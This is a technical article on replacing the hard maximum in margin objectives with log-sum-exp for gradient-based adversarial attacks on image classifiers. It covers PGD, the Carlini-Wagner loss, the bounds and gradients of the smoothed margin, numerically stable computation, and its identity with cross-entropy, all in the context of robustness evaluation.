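# Smoothing max and margin objectives with log-sum-exp in gradient-based adversarial attacks

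## The attack problem and where the maximum comes in

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A gradient-based attack searches for such inputs by computing how the model's output responds to each number in the input, then repeatedly adjusting those numbers in the direction that favors a mistake. Researchers mostly use these attacks to assess a model's robustness, which they measure by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after the attack. An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as any wrong class scores higher than the right one, so the natural quantity to increase contains a maximum over the wrong classes. Log-sum-exp is a smooth function that can replace that maximum.

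### Threat models and budgets

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness means little without a threat model (a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities), because the claim is then either impossible or trivial to falsify.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries. Evaluators usually assume white-box access because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

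An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a budget, ε, which is the maximum distance allowed between the altered input x′ and the original x. Most work on images measures this distance in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The inputs within ε of x form a "ball" around it, and the attacker may use any point in the ball that is still a valid image.

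The most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ distance. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) still treats it as the standard setting. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and attack code rescales these values to the range 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value move up or down by at most eight levels. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Moving all of them by eight levels gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that is common for the same images. However, that ℓ2 budget allows a single value to move by half its full range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

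Neither ball matches what a real attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but they think a model that fails inside such a ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Logits, gaps and the hard margin

A classifier with K classes first computes K raw scores z_1, …, z_K, the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

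All the probabilities share one denominator, and the exponential grows with its argument, so the class with the largest logit also gets the largest probability. The model's decision depends only on which logit is largest.

Write y for the true class and call every other class a rival. The gap of rival j is m_j = z_j − z_y, the amount by which its logit exceeds the true one. The gap is negative as long as the rival is behind. The hard margin is the largest gap:

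M = max over j ≠ y of m_j

The model misclassifies the input exactly when M is above zero, if an exact tie counts as correct. Many papers define the margin with the opposite sign, so that a positive value means a correct answer. An untargeted attack succeeds if any rival class overtakes the true class, which is why M takes a maximum over the rivals. A targeted attack also has a maximum, because the target has to beat every other class.

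Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove that solving this reformulated problem exactly finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. If the largest value of M within the budget is positive, the perturbation that attains it yields an adversarial example, and otherwise the ball contains none. But the guarantee holds only for the true maximiser, and a gradient method on a neural network may well stop somewhere else.

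### Why the attacker needs a surrogate

The attacker wants to maximise the 0–1 error, which is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Gradient methods can't do this directly because the error is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. For example, if the best rival class trails the true class by 0.9, a tiny change to the input might shrink that gap to 0.89, but the error stays at 0. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) starts from this difficulty. The usual way around it is to maximise a surrogate, a function with useful gradients that stands in for the error.

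The most familiar surrogate is cross-entropy, −log p_y, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Robey and colleagues object to its use in attacks because it is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the 0–1 error. Training lowers this bound, which forces the error down, but an attack raises it, which doesn't guarantee that the error increases.

Their counterexample can be illustrated with ten classes and two inputs that the attacker could reach. On input A, the true class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. On input B, the true class has 0.49 and one rival has 0.51, with almost nothing left for the other eight. The model classifies A correctly and B incorrectly, so only B is a successful attack. Yet the cross-entropy is 2.21 on A and only 0.71 on B, so an attacker who maximises it would choose A. The hard margin M ranks the two correctly.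 The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so M is −0.10 on A and +0.04 on B.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that, in practice, cross-entropy and the margin loss perform about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some.

### One step of projected gradient descent

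The standard way to climb a surrogate L inside the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is a historical accident, since the attack goes uphill. For an ℓ∞ budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old)) )

The attack computes the gradient ∇L, which contains one slope for each value in the image. It uses only the sign of each slope, raising the value by α where the slope is positive and lowering it by α where the slope is negative. If a value is then more than ε from the original or outside the valid range, the projection Π moves it to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a value starts at level 120, α is two levels and ε is eight, a slope that stays positive brings the value to 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection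 returns it to 128.

Because the step uses only the signs of the slopes, a value with a slope of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a slope of 10, and multiplying L by a thousand doesn't change the step. Replacing the maximum with a smooth function can therefore alter an ℓ∞ step only where it changes the sign of a slope, or where one of the two gradients is zero. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack moves along the gradient itself, usually rescaled to a fixed length, so the relative sizes of the slopes also matter.

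### Why evaluators want the strongest attack

PGD works poorly when the step size α is badly chosen. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced APGD, which starts with a large step, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. Their AutoAttack combines APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on a rescaled margin loss aimed at nine rival classes in turn, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and a random search that needs no gradients. It counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds.

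An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so robust accuracy measured with any one attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and, for all but one, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

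The choice of surrogate accounts for part of such differences. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026) reported attacks on a CIFAR-10 model at 8/255. Untargeted APGD left the model with 70.28% robust accuracy when it maximized cross-entropy and 68.23% when it maximized the rescaled margin loss, with the same number of steps and nearly the same running time. Targeted APGD lowered this to 67.29% but took about seven times as long. Most comparisons between attack objectives on well-trained models involve differences of around two points.

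Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a model with randomised internal states kept 76.63% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for such models, but only 70.59% on adversarial images made for a different network.

### What is wrong with the gradient of a maximum

It is common to read that the hard margin has no gradient because it contains a maximum. This is true only at ties. Where one rival is strictly ahead of the others, it stays ahead for all sufficiently small changes to the input. Throughout that small region M is simply that rival's gap, and its gradient is the gradient of that gap. (The logits may have kinks of their own, depending on the network, but those affect every surrogate alike.)

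At a tie, the maximum has a range of possible slopes, called subgradients. Boyd states in his Stanford lecture slides that, for convex functions, the subgradients of a maximum are all the weighted averages of the gradients of the tied terms. Software picks one of them. According to the PyTorch documentation for *torch.amax*, *amax* splits the gradient evenly among tied entries, whereas *max*, applied along one axis, passes it to a single entry. Exact ties between logits are rare enough that this choice seldom matters.

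The main problem occurs away from ties, where the gradient of M depends only on the rival that attains the maximum. The gradient also jumps when a different rival does.

Consider a picture of a dog, with logits of 5.00 for dog, 4.10 for cat and 4.00 for horse. The gaps from the dog logit are −0.90 for cat and −1.00 for horse, so cat is the closer rival. The attacker can change two pixels. Each level added to the first pixel raises the cat gap by 0.04 and the horse gap by 0.15. Each level added to the second raises the cat gap by 0.01 and lowers the horse gap by 0.04. With steps of two levels, PGD on the hard margin goes as follows.

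| | Change to the two pixels | Cat gap | Horse gap | Gradient of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | −0.90 | −1.00 | (0.04, 0.01) |
| After one step | (+2, +2) | −0.80 | −0.78 | (0.15, −0.04) |
| After two steps | (+4, 0) | −0.74 | −0.40 | (0.15, −0.04) |

At the start, both slopes of the cat gap are positive, so the first step increases both pixels. This small change puts horse ahead of cat. M rises continuously from −0.90 to −0.78 through the swap, but its gradient changes abruptly. The sign for the second pixel flips, so the second step reverses the first step's change to that pixel. If the attack had aimed at horse from the start, two steps would have brought M to −0.24 instead of −0.40.

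An even average of the two starting gradients is (0.095, −0.015), which has the right signs. Log-sum-exp also averages the gradients, but gives more weight to the rivals that are closer to winning. Averaging does not always help. If the cat gap had risen by 0.05 per level of the second pixel, the average would have had the same sign as cat's gradient for that pixel, and the first step would have been the same.

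In the example, horse takes the lead and keeps it, so the jump does not cause repeated switching. If the gaps are linear in the input and no pixel has hit the edge of the budget, a rival can overtake the leader during a sign step only if its gap is steeper overall, so the lead cannot pass back and forth. Repeated switching requires curved gaps, interference from the budget, or a different kind of objective. Guo and colleagues warn of oscillation, but they maximise the minimum of several losses, where raising the lowest loss can easily leave another one lowest.

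For an untargeted attack, the more serious risk is often that it settles on the wrong rival. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with three classes and an input consisting of a single number. To the right of the original input, one rival's gap rises but stays below zero up to the edge of the budget. To the left, the other rival's gap rises and crosses zero. An attack on the hard margin that starts in the right half increases the first rival's gap and ends on a correctly classified input, even though an adversarial example lies at the opposite edge. With random starting points, this happens half the time, and two independent tries both fail a quarter of the time.

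## Writing the margin objective: the Carlini-Wagner loss

Early attacks on neural networks mostly used cross-entropy. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared it with six other objectives and chose a margin between logits, now called the Carlini-Wagner (C-W) loss. This loss is the hard margin M with its sign reversed and a cut-off that takes effect once the attack has succeeded.

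Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that makes a model choose a wrong class, whereas PGD keeps the change within a fixed budget. Their objective therefore includes the size of the change. Several features of their attack exist only because of this, and an evaluator who uses the loss inside PGD can drop them.

### From a condition to a function

Let t be the target class and C(x′) the class that the model assigns to the altered input x′. The attacker wants to

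minimise D(x, x′) such that C(x′) = t and every value of x′ lies between 0 and 1

where D is a distance. The best-known version of the attack uses ℓ2, and Carlini and Wagner also built versions for ℓ∞ and for the number of altered pixels.

Like the 0–1 error, the condition C(x′) = t has no slope for a gradient method to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is positive until the attack succeeds and zero or negative afterwards. They then move f into the objective with a weight c:

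minimise D(x, x′) + c · f(x′) such that every value of x′ lies between 0 and 1

Because the attack minimises, a low f is good for the attacker, whereas PGD maximises its surrogate.

The constant c sets how heavily the objective weights failure relative to distance. If c is zero, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective. If c is very large, the first steps reduce f without limiting the distance, and the search tends to end on an adversarial example that is farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c at which the attack succeeds is usually a good choice, and they search for it by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. In a test with one of their candidate functions, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 1, gave similar distances for c between 1 and 100, and got worse above that. The smallest successful c gave a distance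 within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

This search takes a lot of computation. To compare their objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the C-W attack as the state of the art for small ℓ2 changes, but too slow for training a model against its own adversarial examples.

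The remaining constraint keeps each value of the image in its valid range. The attack meets it with a change of variables:

x′ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. For example, w = 0 gives x′ = 0.5 and w = 3 gives x′ ≈ 0.998. The attack can therefore adjust w freely without clipping x′.

PGD clips each value after every step. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser that carries over momentum from earlier steps, and clipping moves the point without correcting that momentum. They also tried letting the variable leave the valid range and clipping it only before it enters the model, but a value can then get stuck far outside the range, where the gradient is zero.

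### Seven candidates for f

The 2016 version of the paper defines the candidates for an untargeted attack. The maxima in the table are taken over the rival classes j ≠ y. (u)⁺ means u if u is positive and zero otherwise. Softplus, log(1 + exp(u)), is a smooth version of (u)⁺ and equals the log-sum-exp of u and 0.

| | Function to minimise | Computed from | Mean ℓ2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
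| f1 | log p_y + 1 | probabilities | 2.03 | 100% |
| f2 | (p_y − max p_j)⁺ | probabilities | 1.34 | 78% |
| f3 | softplus(p_y − max p_j) − log 2 | probabilities, with softplus | 1.33 | 53% |
| f4 | (p_y − 0.5)⁺ | probabilities | 1.58 | 73% |
| f5 | −log(2 − 2p_y) | probabilities | 1.11 | 100% |
| f6 | (z_y − max z_j)⁺ | logits | 1.11 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(z_y − max z_j) − log 2 | logits, with softplus | 1.13 | 100% |

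The candidate f1 is negated cross-entropy plus a constant. The candidate f6, which became the C-W loss, is the negated hard margin with a floor at zero.

In f3 and f7, softplus smooths only the outer cut-off at zero. The maximum over rival classes inside it stays hard, so the gradient still jumps when a different rival class becomes the highest-scoring one.

f1, f4 and f5 depend only on the probability of the true class, with no maximum over rivals. When there are more than two classes, all three can therefore be zero or negative, as if the attack had succeeded, while the model still classifies the input correctly. This happens on the input from the previous section, where the true class had probability 0.11 and no rival had more than 0.10. The gradient of f4 is also zero there, so an attack that used f4 would stop.

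Carlini and Wagner tested each function on 1,000 random cases with each of three ways of keeping values in range. The table gives the results for the tanh method. The method made little difference for the better functions. For example, f6 averaged 1.11 with tanh, 1.16 when only the model's input was clipped, and 1.27 with projection.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that the best and worst objectives differ by a factor of three, and that cross-entropy is the worst. Their averages support a weaker claim. In this table, the average distance for cross-entropy is 1.8 times that for f6. In a 2017 revision, which compared targeted attacks, the averages were 4.35 and 3.47, a ratio of 1.25. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, while f2, f3 and f4 failed in 22% to 47% of cases, and their average distances can only include the successes. For someone who wants to know whether an adversarial example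 exists, these failures matter more than larger distances.

The tie between f5 and f6 is more relevant to smoothing. The gradient of f5 combines all the rival classes, because the quantity 1 − p_y inside f5 is their total probability, whereas the gradient of f6 uses only the highest-scoring rival. Both averaged 1.11, so the hard maximum made no visible difference in this experiment.

These experiments are now dated. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2016 version had two convolutional layers and 85% accuracy, when the best networks reached 95%. Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks and networks protected by defensive distillation, which their attack broke, so the results give little evidence about models trained to resist attacks. Their targeted ℓ2 attack always succeeded on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, at an average distance of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Most of those images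 would fall within today's usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so robust accuracy at that budget could hardly have separated one good objective from another.

### The loss and its gradient

For the final attack, Carlini and Wagner turned f6 into a targeted loss and added a parameter κ, which is zero or positive:

f(x′) = max( max over j ≠ t of z_j − z_t, −κ )

The inner maximum finds the strongest competitor of the target, which is often the true class but need not be. The untargeted loss measures the lead of the true class over its best rival:

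f(x′) = max( z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j, −κ ) = max( −M, −κ )

With κ = 0, the untargeted loss is f6, and it stops changing once the true class no longer has the largest logit. With a larger κ, the loss keeps falling until another class's logit exceeds the true class's by κ.

The dog picture from the previous section had logits of 5.00 for dog, 4.10 for cat and 4.00 for horse. Suppose there is also a ship class with a logit of 1.00. The untargeted loss with κ = 0 is 5.00 − 4.10 = 0.90. If the attacker wants the model to classify the picture as a horse, the targeted loss is 5.00 − 4.00 = 1.00. The next table gives the slope of each objective with respect to each logit. The signs follow the PGD convention, so a positive number means that raising the logit helps the attack.

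| | Dog (true) | Cat | Horse | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5.00 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Slope of the untargeted hard margin | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the margin aimed at horse | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Slope of cross-entropy | −0.442 | +0.227 | +0.205 | +0.010 |

Away from ties, the hard margin has a slope of +1 for one logit, −1 for another and 0 for the rest. To get the pixel gradient, the attack multiplies each logit's slope by that logit's gradient with respect to the pixels and adds the results. For the untargeted margin, this gives the gradient of the cat logit minus the gradient of the dog logit. The horse logit has no influence, although it is only 0.10 below the cat logit.

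Cross-entropy gives each rival a slope equal to its probability, so the slope for horse is almost as large as the slope for cat, and the slope for ship is very small. The four slopes add up to zero, as they do for the margins, but the size of the gradient depends on how confident the model is. The true class has a slope of −(1 − p_y), which is −0.442 here. If the dog logit were 20 instead of 5, the probability of dog would be so close to 1 that all four cross-entropy slopes would nearly vanish, while the slopes of the hard margin would still be +1 and −1.

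### Why the objectives performed differently

Carlini and Wagner gave different explanations in the two versions of their paper. In the 2016 version, they explained that log p_y has no lower limit, so an untargeted attack on cross-entropy can keep lowering f1 by moving farther from the original image even after the model is wrong. The attack then finds adversarial examples that the model misclassifies very confidently but that are needlessly far from the original image.

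The 2017 revision first explains the problem. A single weight c has to balance distance against f along the whole path from the clean image to the adversarial one, which works only if the gradient of f stays roughly the same size. For f1, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2^−20 near the clean image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, which is about 520,000 times larger. A c large enough to get the attack moving is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the attack follows f1 greedily and neglects the distance.

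These numbers roughly match the formula for the untargeted f1, whose slope with respect to the true logit is 1 − p_y. The slope is close to 2^−20 when the true class leads a single serious rival by 14 logits, and 2^−1 when the two classes tie.

The same calculation separates the candidates in the first table fairly well. Near a confidently classified image, f4 has a tiny slope of p_y(1 − p_y). The logarithm in f5 cancels the small factor 1 − p_y and leaves a slope of p_y, which is close to 1. The slope of f6 is exactly 1 until the attack succeeds, and the slope of f7 falls only from about 1 to 0.5. These three are the only candidates that start with a large slope, and they had the smallest distances among those that always succeeded. Slope does not explain every result, however. At the clean image, f1 has nearly the same tiny slope as f4, yet f1 never failed and f4 failed in 27% of cases.

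The explanation also depends on the attack being untargeted. A targeted attack with cross-entropy minimises −log p_t, whose slope with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − p_t). When the model is confident in another class, p_t is close to zero and the slope is close to −1. The slope approaches zero only after the model predicts the target class.

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) shows formally that, when the model confidently assigns an image to another class, the gradient of targeted cross-entropy is approximately the difference between the logit gradients of the current class and the target. This is also the gradient of the targeted margin. In the middle of the attack path, where no class has a high probability, the cross-entropy gradient becomes a weighted mixture over several classes and shrinks somewhat.

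They then made 1,000 adversarial examples with each objective for a pretrained ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet. They rescaled the steps so that each one changed the image by the same total amount under every objective, and counted the steps until the model first classified the image as the target.

| Source of each step | Mean number of steps |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 55 |
| Gradient of the target's logit alone | 80 |
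| C-W loss with κ = 20 | 95 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 116 |

Cross-entropy was the fastest and also needed the smallest total ℓ2 change. This contradicts the ranking by Carlini and Wagner, although the two experiments differ in their networks and in how they search. Ozbulak and colleagues rescale each step, which removes the problem of a gradient that changes size, whereas a fixed c exposes it. An evaluator who normalises the gradient, or who uses only its signs as ℓ∞ PGD does, should therefore expect a smaller penalty for using cross-entropy than the 2016 comparison suggests. (If the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, no rescaling can recover it.)

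Ozbulak and colleagues also found that computing the C-W loss took only about 3% longer than computing the fastest objective. The attack is known for being slow because of its long search for the smallest change, and the loss itself adds very little to the running time.

The 2017 revision has two misprints in its list of targeted functions. The printed f1 has the wrong sign, so minimising it would lower the target's probability. The printed f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive, so the function is undefined. The formula −log(2p_t) does what f5 should do. Carlini later used the list in *find bug in paper*, a test of whether language models can spot mathematical errors. Its answer key also counts f3 and f7 as wrong, but they meet the stated definition, because softplus(u) is at most log 2 exactly when u is at most zero.

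### What the cut-off and κ are for

The benefit of the cut-off is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose that the attacker can only move along a line, that the best rival starts 1 logit behind the true class, and that it gains 1 logit per unit of distance d. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is d = 1. With the cut-off, the attack minimises

d² + c · max(1 − d, 0)

If c is 1, the minimum is at d = 0.5 and the attack fails. If c is 2 or more, the minimum is at d = 1, however large c is. The two classes tie there, and a small positive κ takes the attack past the tie. Without the cut-off, the attack minimises d² + c(1 − d), whose minimum is at d = c/2, so c = 10 would give d = 5, five times as far as necessary. The cut-off makes the result much less sensitive to c. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also notes that the loss is zero once the model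 predicts the target class, so the algorithm then minimises the distance directly.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they wanted the smallest change. With a positive κ, the model misclassifies the adversarial examples with more confidence. For example, κ = 20 requires the winning class to be about 485 million times as probable as the runner-up.

Such examples are useful for transfer attacks, in which the attacker crafts an input on one model and tries it on another. Carlini and Wagner trained two models on separate halves of the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset and raised κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the second model rose steadily to nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second model used defensive distillation, reaching that rate took κ = 40. Targeted cross-entropy is less suited to transfer attacks because its gradient fades as the target's probability approaches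 1.

Under a fixed budget, the attack needs neither the cut-off nor κ. The projection already limits the distance, and an input at the edge of the ball is as acceptable as one near the centre.

 

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) accordingly uses the hard margin M alone in its version for PGD. Leaving out the cut-off doesn't affect the attack before its first success, because the gradient is the same. After a success, the attack can stop, or keep the successful input and continue. Papers on fixed-budget attacks therefore often use "C-W loss" to mean plain M.

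*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared objectives in 100-step PGD runs that started from the clean image, without restarts. The margin loss was the most reliable single choice on average, but its advantage over cross-entropy was modest, and cross-entropy did better on some models. Runs that used cross-entropy for some steps and a margin loss for the others always left lower robust accuracy than runs that used either one throughout.

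## Replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp

The smoothed margin replaces the hard margin's maximum with log-sum-exp. Its gradient depends on every rival class, as cross-entropy's does, and keeps a steady size, as the hard margin's does. Cross-entropy is an increasing function of the smoothed margin, so at equal sharpness, an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient takes the same steps with either objective, apart from rounding errors.

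### Definition and bounds

For a sharpness β above zero, the smoothed margin is

S_β = (1/β) log( Σ over j ≠ y of exp(β m_j) )

The exponential makes the largest gap dominate the sum, and the logarithm brings the result back to the scale of the logits.

A short argument shows how close S_β is to the hard margin M. The sum contains the term exp(βM) and otherwise only positive terms, so it is at least exp(βM). It has K − 1 terms, none larger than exp(βM), so it is at most (K − 1) exp(βM). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

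M ≤ S_β ≤ M + log(K − 1)/β

S_β equals M only when there is a single rival, and it reaches the upper limit only when all the rivals tie. The largest possible excess over M is:

| | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 2.20 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 classes | 6.91 | 0.69 |

In *MMA Training*, a paper on training robust classifiers, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) prove these bounds for β = 1 and call the function in that case the soft logit margin loss. They found the gradients of the hard margin unstable because of its jumps, and also objected that the hard margin ignores most of the logits.

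The actual excess depends on how many rivals have gaps close to the largest one. In the dog picture with three rivals, the gaps were −0.90 for cat, −1.00 for horse and −4.00 for ship. S_1 is −0.23, which exceeds M by 0.67, mostly because the gap for horse is close to the gap for cat. S_10 is −0.87, only 0.03 above M.

The excess can also make S_β positive on a correctly classified input. On input A of the earlier ten-class example, where the probabilities are all close together, M is −0.10 but S_1 is 2.09. An attack can maximize S_β but should use M to check whether it has succeeded. This matters most for attacks that look for the smallest change. As Ding and colleagues point out, the nearest input at which S_1 reaches zero is never farther away than the real decision boundary, so an attack that stops there may stop too early.

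### A weighted average of the rivals' gradients

The chain rule gives the gradient of S_β with respect to the input. Differentiating the exponentials produces a factor β, which cancels the 1/β in front of the logarithm:

∇S_β = Σ over j ≠ y of w_j ∇m_j, with w_j = exp(β m_j) / Σ over k ≠ y of exp(β m_k)

The weights w_j are the softmax of the gaps over the rivals alone, so they are positive and add up to 1. The ratio of two weights depends only on β and the difference between their gaps. At β = 10, a rival that trails the leader by 0.1 has 37% of the leader's weight, and one that trails by 1 has less than 0.005%.

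The derivative of S_β is −1 with respect to the true-class logit and w_j with respect to each rival logit. The −1 doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The weights w_j approach those of the hard margin as β grows, and they approach equality as β goes to zero.

The two-pixel example from the first section had only cat and horse as rivals, with gap gradients of (0.04, 0.01) and (0.15, −0.04). At β = 1 their weights are 0.52 and 0.48, so the gradient of S_1 is (0.092, −0.014). The first step therefore lowers the second pixel, whereas the attack on the hard margin raises it. After two steps M is −0.24, compared with −0.40 for the attack on the hard margin. At β = 10 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the gradient has the same signs as at β = 1. Once β is above about 14, cat has more than 80% of the weight and the first step is the same as with the hard margin.

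### How fast the gradient can change

The weights change smoothly as the gaps change, and β limits how fast. The second derivatives of S_β with respect to the gaps are β w_i(1 − w_i) on the diagonal and −β w_i w_j elsewhere. If the gaps move in the direction of a vector v, the curvature along that direction is

β × ( Σ w_j v_j² − (Σ w_j v_j)² )

The expression in brackets is the variance of the entries of v under the weights w, as *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) notes in a proof about learning in games. A variance is never negative, so S_β is convex in the gaps.

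The variance is also bounded above, because numbers in an interval of width R have a variance of at most R²/4. If v has length 1, any two of its entries a and b satisfy (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2, so R² is at most 2 and the variance is at most 1/2. The curvature of S_β in the gaps is therefore at most β/2.

If the gaps move by a distance d, the weights move by at most βd/2. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves this bound for every ℓp distance and shows that no smaller constant works. The worst case is when two rivals are tied for the lead and all others are far behind. Many papers use the larger constant β, which *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) proved. No such constant exists for the hard margin, because when two rivals are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change in the gaps can shift all the weight from one to the other, a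 Euclidean distance of √2.

Raising β brings S_β closer to M but allows more curvature. S_β exceeds M by at most log(K − 1)/β, and its largest curvature is β/2. The product of these two bounds is log(K − 1)/2 for every β, so no choice of β makes both small.

These limits apply to changes in the gaps, not in the pixels. In pixel space, the curvature from log-sum-exp also grows with the square of the network's slopes. The network adds its own curvature and kinks, which remain because log-sum-exp removes only the gradient jumps that the maximum causes.

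### Computing it without overflow

Computing the exponentials as written can overflow or underflow. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) reports that the exponential function overflows when its argument exceeds 88.7 in single precision or 11.0 in half precision (16-bit numbers). At β = 10, the exponential therefore overflows in single precision if a rival leads the true class by 9 logits, and in half precision if it leads by 1.2. If every rival instead trails by more than about 10.3 logits, every exponential rounds to zero in single precision and the logarithm returns minus infinity.

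The remedy is to subtract the largest gap first:

S_β = M + (1/β) log(1 + s), where s = Σ over the rivals other than the leader of exp(−β(M − m_j))

If several rivals tie for the lead, the code treats one of them as the leader. Subtracting the leader's score makes its term exactly 1 and puts every other term between 0 and 1. Nothing can overflow, and any term that rounds to zero was too small to matter. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) describes this subtraction as the standard way to compute softmax.

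Blanchard and colleagues compute log(1 + s) with the library function log1p, because when s is tiny, 1 + s rounds to 1 and the ordinary logarithm returns zero. They also recommend computing each weight as exp(−β(M − m_j))/(1 + s). The formula exp(β m_j − β S_β), which some software uses instead, avoids a division but tends to give larger errors.

The gradient still has no jump even though M appears in the new formula. The formula gives the same value whatever number the code subtracts, so its derivative with respect to that number is zero.

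### Cross-entropy as a function of the smoothed margin

Cross-entropy can also have a sharpness β, which multiplies all logits before the softmax and divides the resulting loss. The softmax then gives the true class probability p_y(β). Ordinary cross-entropy is the case β = 1.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write ordinary cross-entropy as the log-sum-exp of all the logits minus the true logit. Moving the true logit inside the sum turns every logit into a gap. The true class's own gap is zero and contributes exp(0) = 1:

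CE_β = (1/β) log( 1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(β m_j) )

By the definition of S_β, the remaining sum is exp(β S_β). Hence

CE_β = (1/β) log( 1 + exp(β S_β) )

The right-hand side is the softplus of S_β, with a sharpness parameter. It levels off when the true class's logit is far above all the others, so the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks there.

The derivative of softplus supplies the factor between the two gradients:

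∇CE_β = (1 − p_y(β)) ∇S_β

Ding and colleagues prove this for β = 1. The same derivation works for a targeted attack, with the target class in place of the true class and the signs reversed.

Published gradients for a three-class example confirm the formula. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) uses logits of 1, 0.2 and −1.2, which give probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The first class is the true one. The paper reports a gradient of (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07) for cross-entropy and (−1, 1, 0) for the C-W loss. The next table gives more digits and adds the smoothed margin.

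| Objective | True class | First rival | Second rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, β = 1 | −0.359 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Smoothed margin, β = 1 | −1 | 0.802 | 0.198 |
| Cross-entropy, β = 10 | −0.000335 | 0.000335 | 0.0000000003 |
| Smoothed margin, β = 10 | −1 | 0.9999992 | 0.0000008 |
| Hard margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the second row by 1 − p_y = 0.359 gives the first. The values also agree, since S_1 = −0.580 and log(1 + exp(−0.580)) = 0.445 = −log 0.641. At β = 10 the smoothed margin is almost the same as the hard margin, while the cross-entropy gradient has the same direction but is about 1/3,000 as large.

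### What the identity means for an attack

Softplus is strictly increasing, so CE_β and S_β rank all inputs in the same order and have the same maximisers within any budget. Their gradients also point in the same direction everywhere, so PGD takes identical steps with either one if it uses the signs of the gradient or rescales the gradient to a fixed length. The same holds for APGD, which adjusts its step size by checking whether the objective has increased, because an increasing function preserves those comparisons. Any difference between the two in experiments with these attacks at equal sharpness must come from rounding or randomness. Rounding can matter a great deal, because 1 − p_y can round to zero in floating-point arithmetic.

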